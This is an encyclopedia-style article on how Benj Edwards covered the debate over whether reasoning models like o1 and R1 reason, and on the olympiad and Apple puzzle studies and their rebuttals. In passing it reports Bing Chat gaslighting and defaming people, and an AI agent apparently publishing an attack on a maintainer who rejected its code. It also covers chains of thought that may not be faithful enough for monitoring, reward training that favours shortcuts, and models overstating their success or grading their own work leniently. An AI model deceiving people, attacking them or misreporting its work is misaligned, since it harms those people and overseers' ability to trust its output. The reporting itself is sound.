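# Benj Edwards' coverage of debates over whether language models truly reason

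## Edwards, reasoning models and the words he used for them

Benj Edwards is a technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence and the history of technology for the news site Ars Technica, where he was senior AI reporter until early 2026. Reasoning models arrived while he worked there. These are large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, trained to write out long intermediate steps before giving an answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in September 2024 and called what it does reasoning. Some researchers then published studies that questioned the word, and others questioned the studies. Edwards covered the launches and some of the studies, and he kept returning to the question of whether a model that writes something that looks like reasoning is in fact reasoning.

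The debate is hard to settle partly because people use "reasoning" to mean either getting the right answer to a problem that takes several steps or applying a rule that also holds for new cases. The opposite of the second is pattern matching, where a model's answer comes from similarity to examples in its training data. A model could get many right answers by pattern matching, at least until it was given a problem unlike any in that data, so a good score does not by itself show that the model is applying a rule. This account is based on Edwards' headlines, remarks of his quoted by others, and independent writing about him, not on the full text of his Ars Technica articles.

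### How a language model writes

Edwards illustrated the basic mechanism with an example that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in April 2023. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, will usually continue the words "Mary had a" with "little lamb", because its training text probably contains thousands of copies of the rhyme. If "In the hospital" comes first, the continuation changes to something like "baby" or "series of tests".

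What happens underneath is repetitive. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

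Developers train the network by feeding it enormous amounts of text and adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text.

This description doesn't prove that the models only match patterns, though people often take it that way. "Mary had a little lamb" looks like plain recall, but the hospital version requires the earlier words to change what the later ones call up. "Predicts the next token" describes the form of the output, one piece at a time, not the computation that produces the probabilities. A network could predict the last digit of a long sum by having seen that sum before or by adding, and the training objective rewards both equally.

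### From "step by step" to o1 and R1

In May 2022, the paper *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* showed that models did better on many problems if the user added "let's think step by step". The model would then write intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before its answer. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 might first write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. Everything it has written becomes part of its input, so it then has only an easy addition left, rather than having to produce 408 in one go.

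Theory helps explain why writing intermediate steps can help. A transformer, the type of network that nearly all language models use, performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens allows more computation. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, a philosophical paper on these models, cite a 2024 result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers that write intermediate steps can solve a strictly larger class of problems than transformers that answer in a single step. The result concerns what such networks can compute in principle, so one still has to test whether the steps a particular model writes contribute to its answers.

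Prompting drew only on habits that a model had picked up from its training text, but with o1, OpenAI trained the habit directly. Kempt and Lavie explain how this is usually done. Developers often begin by fine-tuning the model on problems with detailed human solutions, which teaches it the format. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from a second model that has learned which solutions people prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a program that checks whether the answer is right, which makes the score much harder to dispute.

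According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one fails. OpenAI published no training data or scoring rule with it, so outsiders could not check this description. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. It reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time per answer.

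Most of o1's impressive figures came from a version that the public did not get until December. The model customers could use that day, o1-preview, solved about 45% of the same problems on a single attempt, which was still a big jump. Human graders did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some ordinary language tasks.

OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the model's thinking. For monitoring to work, OpenAI wrote, the chain had to be "faithful and legible". A chain is faithful to the degree that its written steps reflect what actually produced the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a growing body of research that questions whether they do. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*,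 complained that developers had to pay for tokens they could not see.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, changed that on 20 January 2025 by releasing R1, which performed comparably to o1. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, R1 works through long lines of reasoning without being prompted to, and DeepSeek licensed it freely, so anyone could run it and read everything it wrote. DeepSeek also described its training method, group relative policy optimization, in which the model answers the same question many times and each attempt's score is compared with the group's average. Suppose the model attempts a sum eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average is 0.25, so training makes the two correct attempts, including their steps, more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

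On problems of this kind, the score depends mainly on the final answer, and nobody marks the steps. A chain that reaches the right number by a lucky shortcut earns the same reward as one that gets there by sound argument, which is a large part of why fluent text reveals so little about the process behind it. Still, the method worked and spread quickly. At the start of 2025, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI’s o1 and DeepSeek’s R1 transformed the industry* (2025), models used such strategies only when a user asked, and within the year most new ones used them by default.

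### Quotation marks and the word "simulated"

Edwards' article on o1 appeared on the day of the release under the headline "OpenAI's new 'reasoning' AI models are here: o1-preview and o1-mini". Four days later he wrote about OpenAI's threats to ban users who tried to access the hidden chain of thought. In that article, the word in quotation marks was "thoughts".

Quotation marks can express doubt, but journalists also use them to show that a word is someone else's, and "reasoning" was OpenAI's. Edwards wasn't the only one to use them. The Verge put the same word in quotation marks on the same day. The New York Times left them out of its headline about o1 but used them in December, when OpenAI announced o3, the next model. Kyle Orland, a colleague of Edwards at Ars Technica, used them in an October 2024 headline about an earlier Apple study, but not in January 2025 for an article on R1. Taken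 alone, the marks mostly show that the press had not settled on a usage.

In April 2025, the headline of an article about a study of olympiad mathematics began "New study shows why simulated reasoning AI models" and ended "don't yet live up to their billing". It uses "simulated reasoning" without quotation marks, as the name of a type of product. The criticism is of what the companies had promised, and "yet" allows for later models to do better. Two more headlines followed on 11 June. "With the launch of o3-pro, let's talk about what AI 'reasoning' actually does" appeared a day after OpenAI released that model. "New Apple study challenges whether AI models truly 'reason' through problems" was about Apple's *Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which reported that reasoning models fail completely once a task gets complex enough.

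The wording changes between April and June. "Shows why" implies that the shortfall is established and will be explained, whereas "challenges whether" leaves the point in dispute. The o3-pro headline is about what a model's reasoning does, which one can find out without first agreeing on what reasoning is. That seems the most useful of the three framings. The headlines are good evidence of how Ars Technica presented the subject, but weaker evidence of what Edwards thought about it, because editors often write headlines.

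The word "simulated" matters more than the punctuation, and it is ambiguous. Simulated rain doesn't get anyone wet, but a simulated pocket calculator really does add. Whether simulated reasoning is real reasoning depends on whether reasoning is more like rain or more like addition.

Kempt and Lavie use the same label and side with adding. They think a model can learn reasoning as a behaviour, by imitating what successful reasoners write and then refining it, without fully understanding the concepts involved. If the simulation produces new information and solves problems, they consider it a form of reasoning. They grant that this form is brittle and lacks common sense and any grounding in the physical world. They also want to retire an older and harsher label, "stochastic parrot", which Bender and colleagues coined in 2021 for systems that recombine words without understanding them. Kempt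 and Lavie think it suited earlier models but now does harm, because people who believe a model is a parrot will underestimate the risks.

Kempt and Lavie consider an objection from Felin and Holweg (2024), who distinguish computation, which relates inputs to outputs, from human causal reasoning, which starts with a theory of how the world works and can rule things out as impossible. Kempt and Lavie reply that reasoning models correct themselves, sometimes in the middle of a solution, and so may have more substance than the distinction allows. This reply is too quick, because self-correction shows that the written steps can change the answer, which Felin and Holweg could accept without granting the model any theory of the world. However, their objection is much weaker in arithmetic or algebra, where a solver needs no experience of the world to see that a step is wrong, and much of the dispute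 Edwards covered was about mathematics.

"Simulated reasoning" falls somewhere between calling the models parrots and calling what they do "reasoning", as OpenAI does. Both camps can accept the term, which makes it useful to a reporter, but they can accept it because each takes it to mean something different. On the day of o1's release, Willison wrote that he did not much like the word "reasoning" itself, because it had no robust definition for language models, but that it conveyed well enough what problem the new models were meant to solve.

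### What Edwards said in his own voice

Edwards' own sentences are better evidence than headlines, and Willison quoted a number of them over the years. Willison was a friendly reader whom Edwards often interviewed for articles, and the two held a public conversation for Ars Technica in November 2024. The dates below are when Willison posted each remark.

Microsoft's Bing Chat started to gaslight and defame people soon after its launch. In February 2023 Edwards called it "a superhuman liar" and thought it deeply manipulative to give people the impression that it had feelings. The "Mary had a" example followed in April. On the same day, Willison linked to an Ars Technica article in which Edwards explained why chatbots make things up, a question that involves how they predict text.

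By 14 July 2024 he was more hopeful, within limits. He argued that much of knowledge consists of carrying ideas from one field to another, and that language models could speed up discovery by helping people do this. But he thought they were strongest "as translators of information that you provide", and that humans would make the breakthroughs. Later events could prove this wrong more easily than anything else he said on the subject, because it is a forecast about who will make discoveries. He also made it two months before o1 came out, about models that did not yet have the new training.

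Nine days later, Edwards expressed understandable doubt that the benchmarks companies used to advertise their models were scientifically sound. He preferred leaderboards on which people compare two models' answers and vote. But these votes record which answer people liked better, and a confident wrong argument can win, so the leaderboards are no better a test of reasoning than the benchmarks.

On 30 August 2025, Willison posted the most compressed version of Edwards' outlook, in which Edwards called language models "intelligence without agency" and *vox sine persona*, a voice without a person. Edwards concedes "intelligence" here, without putting it in quotation marks or adding "simulated". He denies that there is anybody behind the voice, which is a separate matter from whether the process that produces the words is sound. Someone could agree with all of this and hold either that the models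 reason or that they match patterns. From Bing Chat onwards, his consistent target was the habit of treating a chatbot as a person, and these remarks commit him to rather little on the narrower question of reasoning.

### The retraction of February 2026

Edwards' time at Ars Technica ended over an error in a different article. On 13 February 2026 the site published a story by him and Orland about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib. Shambaugh had rejected code from what he identified as an AI agent, which had then apparently published an attack on him. The story attributed several sentences to Shambaugh that he had neither said nor written, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported. Ars Technica withdrew the story. On 15 February the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised for quotations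 that an AI tool had fabricated and called them a "serious failure of our standards". He said the editors had reviewed recent work and found no other issues, and that the incident appeared to be isolated.

Edwards publicly took "full responsibility" the same day. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) gives his explanation. He was ill with COVID and working from bed with a fever when he tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog post. The tool failed because the post's mention of harassment triggered a content rule. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, mistook a paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words, and did not check it against the original. He said that he and Orland had written the article themselves and that Orland had no part in the mistake, and he asked Ars Technica to take the story down. On 2 March,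 Maggie Harrison Dupré reported in Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Ars Technica had dismissed him. The retracted story was about an AI agent's conduct and was not one of his articles on whether models reason.

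## The case that the models match patterns

People who think that reasoning models only match patterns usually explain the models' high scores on hard tests by saying that many of the problems, or very similar ones, are already on the internet, and that most tests check only the final answer. The olympiad study in Edwards' April 2025 headline used problems that were hours old, and experts graded every step. The Apple study in his June headline used puzzles that a researcher can make longer without changing the rules. If the models only match patterns, they should do worse the less a problem resembles their training data, and their steps should look right more often than they are. Both studies found a good deal of this in models from early 2025.

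### The olympiad proofs

The USA Mathematical Olympiad, one of the hardest contests for American high-school students, has six problems over two days, and each requires a full proof. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 problems to several reasoning models within hours of the problems' release, so the models had almost certainly not trained on them.

Each model tried every problem four times, with a prompt that asked for a thorough proof and warned against skipping steps. The olympiad publishes no marking scheme, so the team wrote one from solutions posted online, which it checked first. The four graders, who had all been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for one, marked the proofs without seeing the chains of thought. Two graders independently marked each proof out of seven, with partial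 credit for real progress, so a perfect paper would score 42.

| Model | Average score out of 42 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 25% |
| o3 | 9.1 | 22% |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek R1 (original) | 2.0 | 5% |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 4% |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 3% |
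| o1-pro | 1.2 | 3% |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 2% |

Petrov and colleagues added models to the table over time. At the end of April, they reported 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and under 5% for every other model. Because o3, o4-mini and the May version of R1 came out after the problems were public, they may have been trained on them. The graders also did not mark these models' proofs fully blind. The top four models earned nearly all their points on problems 1 and 4, the easiest two. The other seven produced 168 proofs, and only one, by Grok 3 on problem 1, got full marks.

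The graders also noted the first error in each proof. Most often it was faulty logic, such as an unjustified leap or a crucial step that the model treated as trivial. Problem 2, for example, requires a proof about every polynomial of a certain kind. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking picked one polynomial, with roots 1, 2, 3 and so on, worked through the argument for it, and concluded that the result held for all of them. Models also tended to try the same wrong approach in all four attempts.

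Problem 5 was to find the whole numbers k for which a certain formula always gives an integer. QwQ correctly found that the answer is every even number. It then wrote, wrongly, that the problem required a boxed answer, and boxed the number 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training in which a program looks for a boxed final answer and scores it.

The original R1 failed on the same problem because it made an arithmetic error. It had to add the fourth powers of 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7 and 1, and got 1,894,391 instead of 3,395,016. The numbers come in equal pairs, so the total must be even, and anyone who kept the structure of the sum in mind would have seen that an odd total was wrong.

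Not all of this counts against the models. Nine of the 44 attempts at problem 4, a geometry problem, were correct, and all nine used laborious algebra without any geometric insight. Petrov and colleagues find that worrying. But turning geometry into algebra is a general method that works on figures nobody has seen before, so it seems odd to hold its correct use against the models.

The models' false confidence is better evidence for pattern matching. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models presented every attempt as a solution except two by o3 at problem 2. The models also graded finished proofs poorly. Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini grade the whole set, with the marking scheme and a correct solution in its prompt. It gave its own proofs 19.5 out of 42, while the human graders had given them 0.9. One would expect this from a system that has learned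 what proofs look like but not what makes them valid. The newer o4-mini came closer to the human marks, though it favoured proofs by OpenAI's models.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a critic of neural networks since the 1990s, wrote about the study with Ernest Davis in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*. They argued that the models' main problem was their inability to give up, and that failing such hard problems was no disgrace. When the economist Kevin Bryan suggested that better prompts might help, Davis and Marcus replied that human contestants don't need to be told to think hard.

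The low scores themselves are weaker evidence. The olympiad is much harder than the tests on which these models did well, which explains part of the drop. Another part probably comes from training that rewards final answers, which developers can change. GPT-5.5 later reached 98% on the 2026 olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the same research group.

### Why Apple's researchers chose puzzles

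In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) began by questioning mathematics tests of reasoning models. A reasoning model may beat an ordinary one because it reasons better, because it writes far more tokens, or because it saw more of the test problems in training. To separate these explanations, the team compared pairs of models, one with thinking and one without, and gave both the same number of tokens. They counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was correct.

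Thinking made little difference on MATH-500, a standard set of problems. It helped on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and helped more on the 2025 one. The newer exam may have been harder, and thinking may help more on harder problems. Alternatively, 2024 problems may have leaked into the training data. That would explain why the models did worse in 2025 even though human contestants did better, which suggests an easier exam. The team could not tell which explanation was right, so they switched to puzzles whose difficulty they could control.

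In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the left peg to the right peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, numbered from 1 for the smallest, the shortest solution takes seven moves:

1. Disk 1 to the right peg.
2. Disk 2 to the middle peg.
3. Disk 1 to the middle peg, on top of disk 2.
4. Disk 3 to the right peg.
5. Disk 1 to the left peg.
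6. Disk 2 to the right peg, on top of disk 3.
7. Disk 1 to the right peg.

The first three moves get the small disks out of the way, the fourth moves the big one, and the last three put the small ones back on top. The same plan works for any number of disks: move all but the largest aside, move the largest, and bring the rest back. If T(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then

T(n) = 2 · T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1,

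which works out to T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer but adds nothing new to understand. That makes the puzzle a natural test of whether a solver has the rule. The prompt even included the seven moves above, as an example of the format.

Checker jumping starts with n red checkers, a gap and n blue checkers in a row, and the two colours have to swap sides. A checker can step forward into the gap or jump over one checker of the other colour. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes n² jumps, and 2n single steps cover the remaining distance. The minimum number of moves is therefore n² + 2n, or (n + 1)² − 1, which grows much more slowly than the minimum for Tower of Hanoi.

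| n | Moves in Tower of Hanoi | Moves in checker jumping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 5 | 31 | 35 |
| 7 | 127 | 63 |
| 8 | 255 | 80 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 120 |

The other two puzzles were river crossing and blocks world. In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Three pairs need 11 crossings. In blocks world, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a target order, moving only the top block of a stack.

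The team mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3. They chose these models because they could read the models' chains of thought, and added o3-mini where they needed only final answers. They took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. A simulator checked each answer move by move, and one illegal move made the answer wrong. In Tower of Hanoi, a solution with more moves than necessary still counted as correct.

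### What happened as the puzzles grew

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the thinking models and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to about zero, although the thinking models failed at slightly larger sizes. This collapse made the study famous. Claude with thinking was nearly perfect on five disks. R1 solved eight disks 18% of the time and never solved nine. In river crossing, most of the models already failed at three pairs.

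Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first error on ten disks, but on twelve disks it made an error before move 50. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the entire 1,023-move solution for ten. A model need not take the shortest route, but one that was following the rule should not make a mistake sooner in the same opening because there are two more disks. This may be the best evidence in the study that the models were not applying one method consistently.

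The number of thinking tokens rose as the puzzles grew, but unexpectedly started to fall near the point of collapse, even though most of the models were well below their token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

On small puzzles, Claude's chains of thought often reached the right answer early and then continued needlessly. In one chain for two disks, which takes three moves, it found the solution and then went over it repeatedly, at one point writing that it was overthinking. On the hardest puzzles, the chains contained no correct solution, and the model often stuck with an early wrong one. In a chain for river crossing with two pairs, Claude rejected legal crossings because it mistakenly identified violations, then accepted an illegal one that left an actor with the other actor's agent and concluded that nobody had broken a rule.

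Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models pseudocode for solving Hanoi in the prompt, so they only had to carry it out. The models did no better, and their accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Critics objected that the models probably knew this method already, so supplying it would change nothing. The team repeated the experiment with checker jumping and got the same result. But the pseudocode for checker jumping is a search that tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends. A model that carried it out faithfully would have to write much more than the solution, so this is a poor test of whether models can follow simple instructions. The Hanoi result is clearer evidence, because even if the models knew the method, they could not carry it out reliably.

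### From the measurements to the claim

The Apple team measured accuracy, token counts and the position of the first error on four puzzles. From these they inferred that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks", and that the falling token counts point to a fundamental limit. The measurements support the claim about planning puzzles fairly well, at least for the models tested. The claim about a fundamental limit is much broader, since it also covers models that did not exist yet.

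The team ruled out random token selection as the explanation for the collapse. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so a long answer gives it more chances to pick a bad one. When the team made R1 always choose the most probable token, it still collapsed, and on Tower of Hanoi it did so with one fewer disk.

Shojaee and colleagues argue for pattern matching most directly by comparing puzzles. Claude could write out 31 correct moves of Hanoi but failed at river crossing when the answer was only 11 moves long. The team suggest that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so few appeared in the models' training data. Pattern matching would produce this result, but the team had no access to the training data and offered rarity only as a likely explanation. River crossing also requires the solver to check who is with whom on both banks after every trip. The team acknowledge that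 it allows more choices per move, but say the search for 11 moves is still far smaller than the search for 255.

The researchers list other limitations. Puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning, and results on them may not carry over to problems that depend on knowledge of the world. The researchers reached most of the models through the companies' interfaces and could not examine their internal workings. Their method also needs a simulator that can check every step, which few real tasks have. After objections about output limits and unsolvable river puzzles, they dropped the largest sizes of Tower of Hanoi and river crossing.

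### Marcus and the training distribution

Marcus saw the Apple study as confirmation of an argument he had been making since 1998. In his view, neural networks handle new cases that resemble their training examples but tend to fail on others. In an early experiment he described to Communications of the ACM, he trained small networks to copy a binary number from input to output, but showed them only even numbers. They copied some new even numbers correctly and systematically failed on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never needed to produce a 1 in the last place. They had learned something that worked for their examples instead of the rule "copy every digit".

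In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus treats the Tower of Hanoi results as the same failure in a much larger network. Claude scored less than 80% with seven disks and almost never solved eight, although programs that solve the puzzle are freely available online and Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, had solved it by computer in 1957. Marcus worries that someone will see a model succeed with four disks and conclude that it has the general method. He also quotes a message from Mirzadeh, who stressed that the models failed even when given the algorithm and wrote that "their process is not logical and intelligent".

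In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus proposes to remedy this by combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, in which a program represents rules with variables, as algebra does. A rule written for n disks then works for any number of disks.

Marcus concedes that many people also fail at Hanoi with eight disks, which is a weakness in the Apple study. He answers that people build computers to do better than humans at exactly this kind of task, and that a machine with gigabytes of memory should be able to do it. This is a fair argument about which machines to trust, but a weaker one about reasoning, because nobody concludes that a person who fails the eight-disk puzzle can't reason. Long puzzles test memory and care as well as understanding, and Marcus's answer addresses the first two.

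In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus accepts that bigger models might do better, but says outsiders can never know whether the improvement is genuine or comes from training on that particular problem. He is right that this is hard for them to tell, but this argument also makes his position hard to refute, because he can attribute any later success to special training.

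Marcus has held to this view in 2026. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he says a robotics study from Tufts University vindicates Apple's study. The best neural model in the Tufts study solved a three-block version of Hanoi 34% of the time, and none could solve the four-block version. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time and the four-block version 78% of the time. These models control robots, so the result is only weak evidence about the reasoning models that Apple tested. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance and to the proof checker Lean. He doubted that the approach would work in fields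 where nobody can check answers so strictly.

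## The case that the tests were at fault

The most widely shared reply to Apple's study started as a joke. In June 2025 Alex Lawsen of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had Anthropic's Claude Opus write most of a short comment on the study, and he listed "C. Opus" as its first author. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) argued that the accuracy collapse came from the design of Apple's tests. The Decoder reported that Lawsen never meant it as a genuine rebuttal and that it was full of errors. Lawsen, quoted in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), said he learned why people had missed the satire when a researcher told him that many conference submissions are about this bad. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the comment as an "error-ridden joke". That is partly fair, but the comment also contained good arguments, and Apple's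 team changed the study in response to one of them.

### River puzzles with no solution

The first version of Apple's paper tested river crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Those puzzles have no solution. A boat for three people works for at most five pairs, and a boat for two works for at most three.

A boat for four removes the limit on the number of pairs. Two actors cross with their agents, one pair gets out, and the other pair brings the boat back. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the crossings never break the rule. Each round trip moves one pair across, and N pairs need 2N − 3 crossings.

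Apple's simulator gave the models zero on the impossible puzzles whatever they wrote. Opus and Lawsen compared this to penalising a program for correctly reporting that a problem has no solution, but they showed no output in which a model had reported that. A model that wrote illegal crossings would also have scored zero. Either way, the scores on these puzzles were useless as a measure of reasoning.

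Shojaee and colleagues later limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They write that its dynamics "shift considerably" at six pairs, where the best boat holds four, but oddly, they never say outright in their reply to critics that the original puzzles were impossible. They point out that most of the models already failed at three pairs, which can be solved. They are right, so the mistake invalidates the results for the largest puzzles but doesn't change the point at which the models collapsed.

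Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions and ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, including, it seems, on the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed. It also reliably solved 100 pairs with a four-person boat. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences work.

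The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because the shuttle routine above solves it in 197 crossings without any search. Still, finding such a routine and following it for almost 200 crossings without an error looks a lot like applying a rule. The training data is also unlikely to have contained many written-out solutions for 100 pairs. The rerun used a newer model than Apple did, so it doesn't contradict Apple's measurements, but it weakens the general claim that reasoning models can't handle this kind of constraint.

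### Whether the models ran out of room

Opus and Lawsen also blamed the output limit. Their original calculation assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves again at every move, at about five tokens per move, or 5 · (2ⁿ − 1)² tokens for n disks. Eight disks would then need about 325,000 tokens, five times the limit of 64,000, yet DeepSeek's R1 sometimes solved eight disks. They also misapplied their formula, writing that the limit would allow seven or eight disks when the formula gives six.

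A corrected version dated 16 June counts about ten tokens per move, with each move written once. But the limit covers everything a model generates, including its thinking, and Apple's prompt told models to write the complete list of moves for any solution they considered while thinking. A model might therefore write the list twice, once while thinking and once in its answer.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens for two lists |
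|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 40,940 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 655,340 |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't fit the list of moves for thirteen disks, or for twelve if it writes the list twice. Scoring models on those sizes was a mistake, and Shojaee and colleagues at Apple removed every size above twelve. But the token limit doesn't explain a collapse at eight, nine or ten disks. The Apple team adds that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, about 400 tokens into the list.

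### Whether the models gave up

Opus and Lawsen offered another explanation for an early collapse. They argued that models "choose to truncate output", and that Apple's automatic scoring could not distinguish a model that couldn't solve a puzzle from one that had decided not to write everything out. Their only evidence was an output that someone posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

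Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, found something similar when he ran some of Apple's prompts himself. *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Goedecke, 2025) quotes R1's chain of thought for ten disks. R1 wrote that the solution takes 1,023 moves and that generating them all by hand was impossible, then started looking for a shortcut. Even with fewer disks, it tended to write a paragraph or two about how tedious the job would be before doing it.

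Goedecke concludes that at eight or nine disks, Apple's test stops measuring whether a model can work through the moves and starts measuring whether it can invent a way to avoid them, which is much harder and may be impossible. This would also explain why the models used fewer thinking tokens on the largest puzzles, which Apple's team took as a sign of a fundamental limit.

It explains the token counts well but the errors less well. A model that simply stops would leave an incomplete list of correct moves, but Apple's simulator found wrong moves early in the lists. Goedecke's version accounts for this better than Lawsen's, since a model looking for a shortcut may well write bad moves. However, his only evidence was R1's chains of thought, and he said he would concede the point if other models behaved differently.

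The failures on smaller puzzles are harder for both of them to explain. The models failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 crossings, too few for length to explain the failure. They also collapsed on checker jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. Goedecke added a note to his post acknowledging that the best counter-argument he had seen was that he had focused on Tower of Hanoi and neglected the games where models failed sooner.

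### Asking for a program instead

In case long lists were the obstacle, Opus and Lawsen instead asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a Lua program that would print the solution for fifteen disks. They reported "very high accuracy" and answers of under 5,000 tokens, compared with well over 300,000 for the full list. They gave no success rate or number of trials, and admitted in a footnote that they had run too few trials for a statistically strong result.

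According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that a model can instantly write a Python program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks. He considered this a functional understanding of the puzzle, though different from a person's.

A model could reproduce a Tower of Hanoi program from memory, because the program is a standard exercise with countless copies on the web. Shojaee and colleagues refused to allow programs for this reason. They compare a model using tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in an exam, when the teacher already has the answers and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. Asking for a program to solve a version of the puzzle with altered rules and no published solution would have been a far better test, but Opus and Lawsen didn't try this.

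Chan also asked why anyone should judge the model alone when ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter. That's a fair objection for someone deciding whether to use such a system, but it doesn't help much in understanding what the model itself is doing.

Goedecke objects that Apple's team chose puzzles partly because models might have seen the mathematics tests in training, yet the solutions to these famous puzzles are certainly in the training data too. He suspects a streetlight effect, in which researchers study what is easy to study, since one can make a Hanoi puzzle longer simply by adding a disk. Developers also train reasoning models on mathematics and programming, so puzzles may not show the models at their best. Like Marcus, he notes that many people would also fail at long Hanoi puzzles, but he attributes this to a lack of patience rather than an inability to reason.

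### How small errors add up

Long answers are risky even for a system that almost never makes a mistake. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and one wrong token ruins the answer, its chance of writing T tokens perfectly is

P = pᵀ.

If a model gets each token right 99.99% of the time, it has about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error, which is roughly the length of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi answer. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance falls below 0.005%. Opus and Lawsen gave these figures while describing an argument they rejected, because the calculation assumes that a model can't notice the problem and adapt. Other people have used the argument to excuse the models, since it predicts that their results would collapse even if they understood the puzzle.

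In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the formula to calculate how many steps a task can have before a model's chance of completing it without error falls to half. If p is the accuracy per step, the length is ln(0.5) / ln(p), or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. The increase from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on an ordinary test, but it makes the possible task ten times longer.

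But a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results. If the first error on eight disks typically comes at move 40 and every move is equally likely to be wrong, the model gets about 97.5% of its moves right. At that rate, it should solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time, yet Claude was nearly perfect at that size. A constant rate also can't explain why Claude went wrong sooner on twelve disks than on ten. The error rate per move seems to rise as the puzzle grows.

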